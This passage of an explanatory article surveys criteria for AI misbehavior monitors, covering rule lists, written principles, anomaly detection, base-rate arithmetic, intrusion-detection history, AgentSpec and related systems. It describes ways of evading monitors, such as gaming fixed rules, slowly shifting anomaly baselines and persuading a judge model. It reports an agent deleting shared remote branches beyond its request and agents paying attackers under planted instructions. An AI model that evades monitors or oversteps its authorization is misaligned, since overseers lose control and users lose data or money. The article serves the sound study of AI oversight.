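# Rule lists, written principles and anomaly detection as criteria for flagging AI misbehavior

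## The three criteria and how a monitor is scored

In AI safety, a monitor is a program or model that examines an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal state and flags possible misbehavior. Developers use monitors because training does not reliably keep a model from doing harm, and because no staff could read everything a widely used model produces. Monitoring has become more important with agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, known as tool calls, through software tools. An agent that writes software may make hundreds of tool calls in an afternoon, any of which could delete a file or send data to a stranger.

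Every monitor needs a criterion for what to flag. A rule list sets out specific prohibitions or permissions, which the monitor checks one by one. A written principle is a general standard in ordinary language, such as "stay within what the user authorized", that a model has to interpret for each case. In anomaly detection, developers take a sample of behavior as normal and the monitor flags whatever differs statistically from it, so no one has to specify what is wrong.

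Computer security drew part of this distinction long before AI agents existed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, distinguished "policy detection", where someone decides in advance which behavior is undesirable, from anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. Written principles became a criterion for machines later, because applying them requires a program that can interpret ordinary language.

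### One deletion, judged three ways

A small incident shows how the three criteria can lead to different verdicts. Programmers who use the version-control program Git keep parallel lines of work called branches, some on their own machines and some on a server the whole team shares. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the AI company's internal log of agent misbehavior. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic thinks this action should be blocked because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent was overeager rather than hostile, and did more than the user had intended.

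Suppose the monitor's only rule forbids one particular delete command. Git's manual gives two ways to write the same deletion, one with a `--delete` option and one with a colon before the branch name, and a rule that matches only one of them misses the other. Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that a fixed permission rule matches the text of a command, so it misses the same program invoked in another form and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The monitor would also have flagged the agent for following instructions if the user had named four branches and asked for their removal from the server.

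A principle about staying within what the user authorized handles both of those variations, because it applies however the command is spelled and permits what the user explicitly requested. Anthropic's configuration guide similarly says that asking for a general clean-up of a repository does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites shared history, while asking for a force-push of a named branch does. The principle's weakness is that it depends on interpretation. A judge could read "old branches" as including those on the server, and would then allow the deletion.

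Now suppose the monitor has only a profile of the commands that this agent usually runs. If the agent normally edits files and runs tests, a bulk deletion on the server is unusual, so the monitor flags it even if nobody thought about branches beforehand. But the monitor passes the same command in a project where the agent prunes the server every Friday, whether or not the user wanted the deletion this time. It would also flag the agent's first use of a harmless new tool. The overlap between unusual and harmful conduct therefore depends on the project.

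### The criterion and the machinery

The rule in this example failed partly because a simple text matcher applied it, but a language model can apply a rule list instead. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quoted some of the default rules in Claude Code's permission classifier. One of them, "Git Destructive", prohibits force pushing, deleting remote branches and rewriting remote history. A language model reads the rule and decides whether an action falls under it, so the rule covers the deletion under either spelling. A rule list still misses harms that nobody put on it, whether a text matcher or a language model applies it.

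A developer can also write a policy in ordinary language, have people or a language model label thousands of examples under it, and train a small classifier on the labels. The policy is still the criterion, even though the classifier doesn't use its text when classifying new cases. A mistake may come from the policy's text, the labels or the training, and an error rate alone doesn't show which. Although the classifier is statistical, it isn't an anomaly detector in the strict sense, because it learned from examples of harm, while an anomaly detector needs only a sample of normal behavior.

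Willison distrusts AI-based protection against hijacked agents because it is non-deterministic, and prefers a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts files and network connections in a fixed way. His objection applies to any criterion that a language model interprets, including a rule list. A text matcher always gives the same answer for the same input, but that answer can still be wrong.

### Four questions

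We can compare the criteria by how well they cover misbehavior that nobody foresaw, how many false alarms they raise, how easily an agent or an attacker can game them, and whether the person who receives a flag can understand the reason for it.

People usually expect anomaly detection to do best at catching unforeseen misbehavior. In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson writes that it promises to detect novel attacks, as well as abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to write into a policy. Signature detection, that field's equivalent of a rule list, has difficulty with novel attacks. Each criterion can be gamed in a different way. Someone who knows a fixed rule can look for conduct just outside it. Axelsson noted that an intruder may gradually teach an anomaly detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. A model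 that interprets a principle can be persuaded, which is why Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the record its classifier reads, since the agent might otherwise supply a convincing excuse.

Flags also differ in how much they explain. When Claude Code's classifier denies an action, the notice can include the name of the matched rule, and Anthropic's guide explains how to look up the rule's full wording. A judgment under a broad principle can come with a written reason, though even a fluent reason may not be the true cause of the verdict. An anomaly score alone shows only that something is unusual, so an analyst has to work out what it is and whether it matters.

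### Counting the errors

False alarms call for some arithmetic. Take an invented monitor that examines 10,000 actions by an agent, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that it misses, 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 90 of 585, or about 15%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, 1%.

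Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is almost useless for judging this monitor. Its accuracy is about 95%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would reach 99%. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reject accuracy for this reason in biology, where researchers often look for a few positive cases among many negative ones.

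Many monitors score each case and flag those above a threshold chosen by an operator. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless cases. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Axelsson illustrates flagging everything with a clown detector that responds to large red noses, and so finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

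### Rare harm and false alarms

The false positive rate and recall each describe one column of the table. Precision describes a row, which mixes the two groups, and so it changes whenever their relative sizes change. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. It turns the probability of a flag given harm, which a test can measure, into the probability of harm given a flag, which is what an operator wants to know:

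P(harm | flag) = P(flag | harm) × P(harm) / P(flag)

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Harmful cases with a flag make up a share r × b of all cases. Harmless cases with a flag make up f × (1 − b). The two together are P(flag), so

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%, as before. When harm is rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so at least half of the flags are real only if f is no larger than about r × b. This means the false positive rate has to be roughly as small as the base rate.

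People tend to ignore the base rate when they estimate such numbers, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then applied the same reasoning to a hypothetical computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, which produces a million log records a day. An average intrusion touches ten records, so he grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten each. He assumed two intrusions a day, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, there would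 be one false alarm a day, and about two thirds of alarms would be real. Recall matters much less. If it drops from 100% to 70% at that lower false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real falls only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits such a system.

His inputs were assumptions that he called subjective. The base rate for AI misbehavior is at least as uncertain. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 1,000 agent trajectories (a trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task) to test whether a monitor can predict an unethical act from the innocent-looking steps before it. It assumes a base rate of 8%, the approximate share of malicious requests among real users' queries, and acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. Even at 8%, only 44% of the flags from a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false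 positive rate would be correct. Of seven models tested as monitors, none had both a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had no false positives but missed 31% of the unethical trajectories, while Google's Gemma3-27B missed 14% but had a precision of 35%.

Published evaluations can hide this problem, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied monitors for agents that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in something the agent reads. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. In their own comparison, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 at an attack rate of 2%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.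 Changing only the share of harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks moved precision between 0.039 and 0.117. A false positive rate measured on one stream of harmless work may therefore not hold for another.

Richardson and colleagues defend AUROC because it does not depend on how common positives are, the same property that makes it look suspect here. In their simulations, the same classifier kept the same AUROC whether positives were half of the cases or 1 in 100, while precision at a single threshold could fall from 0.87 to 0.39 as positives went from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. They argue for comparing classifiers by AUROC, since precision depends on the dataset as much as on the classifier. That seems right for ranking two monitors in a laboratory, but it does not help someone decide whether to switch one on. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area only where the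 false positive rate is low, for instance below 10%. This is an improvement, but Axelsson's installation needed a rate ten thousand times lower than that.

### What a flag sets off

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what a flag does. Suppose a flag blocks the action, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions in a session and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 63%. That would be intolerable if a block ended the session. Anthropic instead returns the denial to the agent with a reason and lets it try a safer approach. This makes false positives "survivable", in Anthropic's word, because the agent usually has to retry only once.

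A flag can also trigger a second, more careful check. By Bayes' rule, this raises precision because the precision of the first check becomes the base rate of the second. In the table, 90 of the 585 flagged actions were harmful. If a second check with the same error rates examines only those 585, it keeps 81 harmful actions and about 25 harmless ones. Precision rises from 15% to about 77%, but nine more harmful actions are missed. Real gains are likely to be smaller, since harmless actions wrongly flagged by one check are often wrongly flagged by another.

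Calling a human is the most burdensome response, and people tire of repeated alerts. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most of them would have stopped trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts were false. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some direct evidence for coding agents. In the experiment it reports, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands one at a time, and a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the prompts. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic replacement. These caveats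 cast less doubt on the decline over a session than on the overall refusal rate. Claude Code's automatic mode leaves routine approvals to its classifier and returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

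## Attack signatures and anomaly detection in network security

Network security teams have used both rule lists and anomaly detection for decades. A network intrusion detection system inspects a copy of the traffic at one point in a network, such as the link between an office and the internet, and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. The alerts usually go to a security operations center, where analysts decide which ones need a response.

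### How a signature works

Signature detection, also called misuse detection, compares traffic with patterns taken from known attacks. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a web request that contains the path of the file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts. Ordinary visitors have no reason to request that file, so the path alone is good evidence of an attack.

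*How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) calls the open-source program Suricata the de facto standard for this work. A Suricata rule begins with a header that gives the action to take and the protocol and direction of the traffic. The body specifies which part of a message to search and what text or bytes to look for. It can also limit how often the rule raises an alert.

Two rules for detecting the same leak show how much the choice of pattern matters. The leak is a page, generated by a function called phpinfo, that reveals a web server's software and settings to anyone who opens it. The weaker rule searches incoming requests for "/phpinfo." in the address. It raises an alert whenever a stranger asks for such a page, even if the server doesn't have one, and it misses the page if an administrator saved it under another name. The better rule searches the server's outgoing traffic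 for a title tag with "phpinfo" within the next 20 bytes, so it responds to the leak itself. It also raises at most one alert per server every three minutes.

Teuwen and colleagues asked 60 participants, mostly students, to write rules for four scenarios, and collected 3,146 valid ones. Participants could test their rules on a few samples of malicious and harmless traffic, but not on a hidden set that included newer and more complex attacks. The rules often failed to generalize to the hidden samples, and participants' prior experience made little difference to rule quality. People write signatures from examples they have seen, and the signatures tend to cover only attacks similar to those examples.

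Old attacks can escape a current rule list. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) tested Suricata, with up-to-date community rules, by replaying traffic recorded in 2011 from Neris, a network of hijacked computers. The paper attributes Suricata's misses to the absence of a matching rule, but it was unclear whether nobody had written one or maintainers had retired it. The test used a single recording, and the paper promotes a rival detector.

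### Profiles of normal activity

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) set out the alternative, anomaly detection. Denning assumed that someone abusing a computer would behave differently from its normal users. For example, a person guessing passwords would cause an unusual number of failed logins, and an intruder using a stolen account might log in at odd hours. The associated IDES system built a profile of each user from measures such as login frequency, password failures, session length and use of computing resources.

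The method has a training phase and a detection phase. In one of Denning's statistical models, the system records a measure over time and calculates its mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then flags a new observation x if

|x − μ| > d × σ

where d sets how large a departure the operator will tolerate. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/d² of observations fall that far from the mean, whatever their distribution. For d = 4 that is 6.25%. If the measure follows a bell curve, the true figure is about 0.006%, roughly a thousand times lower. The same threshold can therefore produce very different numbers of false alarms, depending on the shape of normal activity.

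Some early systems combined profiles with rules. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, describes a prototype at Los Alamos National Laboratory that summarized each user's activity in a weekly profile and compared it with rules written by security experts to determine whether the activity was suspicious.

### Why so few anomaly detectors were deployed

By 2010, researchers had published many network anomaly detectors, using almost every technique in machine learning. But *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) found hardly any in use. Operators used Snort, an older signature program whose rules resemble Suricata's. The paper argued that detecting network attacks was unusually hard for machine learning.

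Machine learning works best when it has examples of every class it must tell apart. A spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspect, which Sommer and Paxson call a closed-world assumption. A detector trained on a month without quarterly accounts may report an attack the first time the finance department runs them. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning was probably better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding new ones, although finding new attacks was the main reason for wanting anomaly detection.

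Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation, where a customer ignores a bad book suggestion from Amazon. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack may give an attacker control of a network. Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones, as Axelsson had calculated.

A detector may report that a computer sent ten times its usual volume of data overnight, which could be theft or a backup. Sommer and Paxson called this distance between "unusual" and "malicious" the semantic gap. Statistics alone can't close it, because whether an activity is acceptable depends partly on local policy. File-sharing software might break the rules at a bank but be allowed in a student residence.

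Normal traffic is itself hard to define. Sommer and Paxson point to recordings that Leland and colleagues made on a local network in August 1989. The traffic came in bursts that looked much the same whether the researchers counted packets every hundredth of a second or every 100 seconds. If the fluctuations were independent, averaging over m intervals would divide their variance by m. In this kind of traffic, it divides the variance only by m^β, with β between 0 and 1. If β were 0.4, for example, moving from hundredths of a second to 100-second windows (m = 10,000) would shrink the typical fluctuation about sixfold instead of a hundredfold. Longer windows therefore smooth out harmless bursts much less than a detector's designer might expect.

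Researchers also lacked realistic traffic to test on, since organizations rarely share recordings that contain private communications. Many relied on traffic that a US military program had simulated in 1998 and 1999. In 2003, Mahoney and Chan found that packets in some of the simulated attacks had limits on how many routers they could cross that almost never appeared in the background traffic. A detector could score well by checking this field, even though the difference was an accident of the simulation. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of industrial network security, still lists KDD'99, a dataset derived from the 1998 simulation, among those used to train classifiers.

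Finally, attackers can adapt by slowly shifting what a detector treats as normal, as Axelsson noted, or by disguising an attack to fit the existing profile. Fogla and colleagues showed in 2006 that an attack could imitate the mix of bytes in a target's ordinary traffic. Sommer and Paxson considered evasion a smaller practical problem than the others, because tailoring an attack to one detector takes effort and most attackers don't need to do it. Their argument applies less to an organization that a capable attacker has singled out.

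### Narrower detectors

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers working on anomaly detection to begin with a particular threat and environment, and then explain why the chosen features should separate attacks from normal use. Rimmer and colleagues describe a case that fits this advice, in which attackers put program code into a website field that normally holds something like a name or a number. A detector that learns which characters usually appear in the field can flag the code, and an analyst can see why.

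They also wanted researchers to examine individual errors and successes by hand. A good score means little if no one knows what produced it, and this inspection could have exposed the accident in the simulated data. To reduce the harm from mistakes, they suggested grouping related alerts and using additional information to filter them before an analyst sees them.

However, narrowing the task leaves some attacks undetected. The website detector can catch new malicious code in a field it watches, but it does not protect against a stolen password. The more precisely its designers specify the threat, the more its coverage depends on what they foresaw, as with a rule list.

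### What security teams use now

Signatures prevailed even though they produce many alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) studied alerts from Suricata at two customers of a commercial security operations center. Over 390 days, the rules raised about 30 million alerts, while the center recorded 42 incidents, or roughly 700,000 alerts for each incident. The center counted an incident only when at least one step of an attack had succeeded, so many of the other alerts may have concerned real attempts that failed. The study also included noisy rules that the center normally suppresses.

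A minority of rules caused most of the alerts, which helps explain why operators put up with signatures. Each alert identifies the pattern that triggered it, and a center can switch off or rewrite one bad rule without changing the others. Raising the threshold of a general anomaly detector also reduces false alarms, but it can hide real attacks of many kinds.

Teuwen and Zambon found that rules based on specific indicators of a known compromise contributed most to detecting incidents. Rules written to match a more general characteristic, in the hope of catching more variants, created significantly more unnecessary work. Broader coverage therefore brings more false alarms in rule lists, as it does in anomaly detection, though the problem is milder.

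Behavioral detection has nonetheless become common since 2010. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 53% of the security professionals surveyed by SANS, a training organization, said they used machine learning to detect threats. Their ratings of several kinds of tool are below.

| Tool | Extremely effective | Effective |
|---|---:|---:|
| Endpoint detection and response | 43% | 46% |
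| Intrusion detection and prevention systems | 19% | 59% |
| Behavior-based analysis | 20% | 47% |
| AI or machine-learning tools | 16% | 36% |

Endpoint tools, which watch individual computers, commonly combine known indicators of attack with behavioral detection, so their high rating can't be credited to either method alone. The ratings are also opinions rather than measured detection rates. In the same survey, 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier.

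The next SANS survey, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), asked what prompts a security team to respond. Respondents cited endpoint alerts (86%), automated alerts from systems that collect logs (78%) and reports from users (77%), so people who notice something odd remain an important source of detections. Although 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. These tools include more than anomaly detection, so the figures don't show how many teams rely on learned profiles of normal traffic.

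Encryption has strengthened the case for behavioral methods. A signature can't match text the program can't read, and decrypting traffic to inspect it weakens its privacy. Rimmer and colleagues describe an alternative that uses only summaries of each connection, such as its duration and number of packets. These summaries are available even when traffic is encrypted and suit anomaly detection, but they give an analyst less information for deciding what an alert means.

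*Cyber security of OT networks* reports that systems combining signatures with anomaly detection consistently achieve higher detection rates and fewer false alarms than either method alone. Running both methods doesn't guarantee this. If an alert from either one counts, the combination catches at least as many attacks as each method alone but also produces the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. To improve on both measures, the system must weigh the two kinds of evidence together or use one to interpret the other. *Enhancing Anomaly Resilience in Research Networks* (2026) still names the semantic gap and the heavy burden of false positives as obstacles on fast networks.

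### Which difficulties carry over to AI agents

The semantic gap changes most, because an agent usually receives its task in words. Suppose an agent sends several gigabytes to a server it has never contacted. A network detector would flag the transfer as unusual. A monitor with access to the user's request could also compare the transfer with the task, which might be to move a photo archive to a new storage provider or to correct a typo on a website. An anomaly score does not include this comparison, so someone has to add a judgment about what the request permits, which amounts to using a written principle.

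Developers can also obtain examples of misbehavior more easily than network defenders can. They can run an agent thousands of times in a simulated environment, try to provoke harmful actions, label the results and train an ordinary classifier on them. But these examples cover only the kinds of misbehavior that the simulations produce, so conduct that nobody anticipated remains difficult to detect.

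Normal behavior varies for AI agents much as it does for network traffic. A general-purpose agent may edit software in the morning and book flights in the afternoon, and a new version of the underlying model can suddenly change how it behaves. Sommer and Paxson's advice to narrow the task also applies to agents. A profile of normal behavior is much more useful for an agent that only processes invoices than for one that does whatever its user asks.

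When collecting test data, a developer can usually read an agent's commands and messages in full, whereas encryption can hide the contents of network traffic. But records of real work still contain private information, and tests can still misrepresent how rare attacks are, as Abbasi and colleagues found when they audited earlier evaluations.

False alarms can be less of a burden when a monitor sends a blocked action back to the agent for another attempt, as Claude Code does, instead of calling an analyst. Evasion may be harder to deal with than in the network setting Sommer and Paxson discussed, because the agent itself may try to avoid detection, as well as outside attackers. A capable agent could tailor its behavior to a particular monitor with far less effort than a human attacker would need.

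## AgentSpec: rules on agent actions that a program checks

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules about an AI agent's actions and a program that checks those rules while the agent works. The program checks actions roughly as Suricata checks network traffic. Ordinary code tests whether an action matches a rule, so AgentSpec is close to a pure rule list.

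### From trigger to outcome

Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as an attempt to run code, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of a task. Each condition is a short function that returns true or false, such as one that checks whether a command deletes files. If the event occurs and every condition is true, the agent has broken the rule. AgentSpec can then stop the task, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or tell the agent's language model about the violation and let it plan a different step.

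This rule is meant to keep a household robot from ruining things with liquid:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

Suppose a user tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The robot can find the mug, fill it, pick it up and find the laptop without triggering the rule. When the robot is about to pour, AgentSpec looks up the target in a list of objects that may get wet. The laptop isn't on the list, so the condition is true (the exclamation mark means "not") and AgentSpec ends the task before the robot pours. A houseplant is on the list, so the robot may water it. But if the rule's author forgot to list the kitchen sink, the robot couldn't empty a mug there either.

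### Results for code, robots and driving

For code, Wang and colleagues used 750 prompts that ask an agent to do something risky, 30 in each of 25 categories, and wrote one rule per category. The agent tried to run code for 422 of the prompts, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. In two categories the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the prompt had asked for, so the rules had nothing to flag. Without those categories the share is 91%, in line with the paper's headline figure of over 90%. Most of the other unflagged programs came from one category, side-channel weaknesses, which leak secrets through indirect signs such as timing. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in that category.

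The researchers also reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm, even though every prompt asked for something risky. The false alarms included all 24 programs flagged for unsafe deserialization, which means turning stored data back into working objects without checking it. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, and the false positive rate in normal use is unknown.

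The robot test had 250 hazardous tasks in ten categories. Without rules, the robot completed between 0% and 79% of them, depending on the category. With 12 rules it completed none, and the pouring rule accounted for 96 of the tasks. The rules slightly reduced the robot's success rate on safe tasks, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The researchers also tested rules on eight driving scenarios in which the Apollo driving software had broken a traffic law, collided with something or failed to finish its journey. Six rules, adapted from earlier work, prevented these problems in every run. Some of the rules adjust the car's driving instead of stopping it. For example, one increases the following distance when another vehicle is within ten meters.

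Testing the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average for code and 1.11 for the robot, compared with average task times of 25.4 and 9.8 seconds. Loading the rules added another 1.42 milliseconds. The paper gives no separate figure for driving.

These are good results for hazards already described. The authors wrote the code rules from the benchmark's own risk descriptions, so the experiments give little evidence about how the rules handle misbehavior that nobody foresaw.

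### When a language model writes the rules

Wang and colleagues then asked OpenAI's o1, a leading model in early 2025, to write the rules. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, three sample rules and, for the code and robot agents, a tenth of the benchmark cases as examples. They tested its rules on the remaining cases.

| Domain | Risky cases | Handwritten rules | Rules written by o1 |
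|---|---:|---|---|
| Code | 750 | Flagged 333 of 422 attempts | Stopped 87% of test cases |
| Household robot | 250 | Stopped every hazardous task | Stopped 96% of test cases |
| Driving | 8 | Prevented all 8 violations | Prevented 5 of 8 violations |

For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but the labels appear to be swapped. Elsewhere it gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall. That share equals 215 of the 225 test cases, while no whole number of cases out of 225 gives 70.96%. If the 215 correct flags were 70.96% of all flags, there were 303 flags, 88 of them false alarms. It is therefore likely that o1's rules caught nearly all the risky cases and that about three in ten of their flags were false alarms.

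The individual errors fit this reading. Given the vague instruction not to pour liquids in ways that cause harm, o1 banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. It also wrote rules that were too narrow. One missed a kettle full of wine on a stove, and some of the code rules protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. In driving, o1 applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. A person reviewing the rules could notice a blanket ban on pouring more easily than a missing file.

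### What a fixed rule offers

Because the conditions are ordinary code, the same input always produces the same result. An operator can therefore run a new rule on old trajectories and see exactly which actions it would have blocked. What happens after the check may vary if a person or a language model makes the enforcement decision.

The broken rule also explains why an action was flagged, which helps both the analyst and the agent. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that enforces rules inside a computer's operating system and tested it on 114 violations by coding agents. When the system told the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply, the agent complied after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when the system only refused the action.

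Checking fixed rules is also much faster than asking a language model about every action. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated airline customer service. The fixed rules took about 3 microseconds per check. A language model that read the conversation before each change to a booking made the simulations 74% longer, and the agents' success at their tasks did not differ significantly.

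### Where fixed rules fall short

A rule tests only the conditions that its author named. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) applied AgentSpec rules written for one set of tools to another set, and the rules caught almost nothing. A rule about sending messages in a chat program, for example, doesn't apply to email. Some failures involve no suspicious operation. The small AgentSpec rule set tested in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) covered deleting files, sending data out and accessing system files, but the failures in that study included agents that had drifted from their role or rewritten their goal.

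Other violations appear only across several steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, give the example of an agent that processes video from a moving car. It estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to pick out moving objects, but skipped a required check in between. Each step looked normal by itself. On 152 recorded runs, many with violations of this kind, AgentSpec had a recall of 47% and a precision of 74%. On the household-robot benchmark, where a single action usually reveals the hazard, the same researchers measured a recall of 93% and a precision of 99%. They were promoting a competing system, but the difference between the two benchmarks is more informative than either set of scores.

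An agent can also cause the same effect through many actions. Zheng and colleagues tested pattern-matching rules of the kind used by AgentSpec and by Claude Code users who write their own permission rules. The rules led to a correct outcome in only 38 of the 114 violations, and in almost none where the prohibited effect happened inside another program the agent had started. ActPlane handled 86, because the operating system can observe what those other programs do. Checking closer to the effect helps a good deal, but someone still has to have named the effect.

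The hardest limit is that some policies depend on the user's permission. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents, and found 1,127 policies whose violation would show up in the agent's actions or files. Only 26.4% contained everything needed to write a rule. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs its tests, and 9.4% depended on the current request or the user's approval.

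AgentSpec can deal with this by asking the user. One of its sample rules requires confirmation before the agent sends money to anyone outside the family. The alternative is to check a condition that stands in for the user's intent, but such a condition can block legitimate actions and allow unwanted ones. Yu and colleagues' banking rules allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. They blocked every attempt to pay an attacker's account, but they also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. In 8 of 288 runs with planted instructions, the agent sent an unrequested payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rules allowed.

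### Deriving the rules from a written policy

Many organizations already have policies that describe what an agent may do. Automatically translating these policies into rules could cover far more behavior than a programmer has time to encode by hand.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract rules from regulations and company handbooks and rewrite them in formal logic. Further passes split up vague rules and merged duplicates. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules, uses models and other tools to decide whether each condition holds, and then checks the logic with a program. On a benchmark of web agents under attack, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the rules that the agents violated, with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

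This loses much of AgentSpec's appeal. A check takes over 30 seconds, and the verdict depends on how a model interprets the situation. Chen and colleagues also expected some of the extracted rules to be wrong, so they gave each one a learned weight. ShieldAgent compares how well the weighted rules would be satisfied if the agent took the action and if it didn't. A bad rule then causes fewer false alarms, but an action that breaks a rule is no longer certain to be blocked.

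NOMOS uses a language model to help write rules, but not to check actions as they happen. People first write a fixed list of conditions, such as whether a ticket is basic economy. A model then matches each clause of the policy to a condition and to the tools the clause should govern, and a program looks for rules that cannot work. Yu and colleagues found such defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. One policy required authenticating customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools needed for authentication. In a separate test without the defect checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

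With the checks in place, the share of the agent's changes to bookings or orders that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. If the policy is read as letting a single "yes" from the customer cover several announced changes, the rates without the checks are 36.8% and 13.6%, and the rules still reduce violations substantially. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 26 broke clauses that the translation had left out.

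Rules that run properly but misstate the policy are harder to find. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue. The rule passed all the defect checks. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying old conversations, in which it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. The replay did not flag an airline rule that wrongly blocked cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets. The handwritten rules used for comparison contained the same error, so people can mistranslate a policy too.

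Li and colleagues' VIGIL also translates written specifications, but its rules can refer to the whole trajectory. On the 152 runs where AgentSpec did poorly, VIGIL had a recall of 96% and a precision of 90%. Both systems worked from the same policies, so the improvement came from more expressive rules rather than a longer list. Some of VIGIL's false alarms came from translation errors. In one case, the model dropped the word "bulk" from a restriction on bulk calendar changes, and the resulting rule flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

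Automatic translation therefore widens coverage but introduces errors. It covers only conduct that the policy mentions, whereas TraceAegis learns constraints from normal runs. Software can find a rule that blocks itself, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can directly check whether a formal policy always agrees with its source, because ordinary language is ambiguous. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to guarantee that each action it admits satisfies the formal policy, but that guarantee would hold even for a mistranslated policy.

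## Constitutional Classifiers: a list of categories used to train a filter

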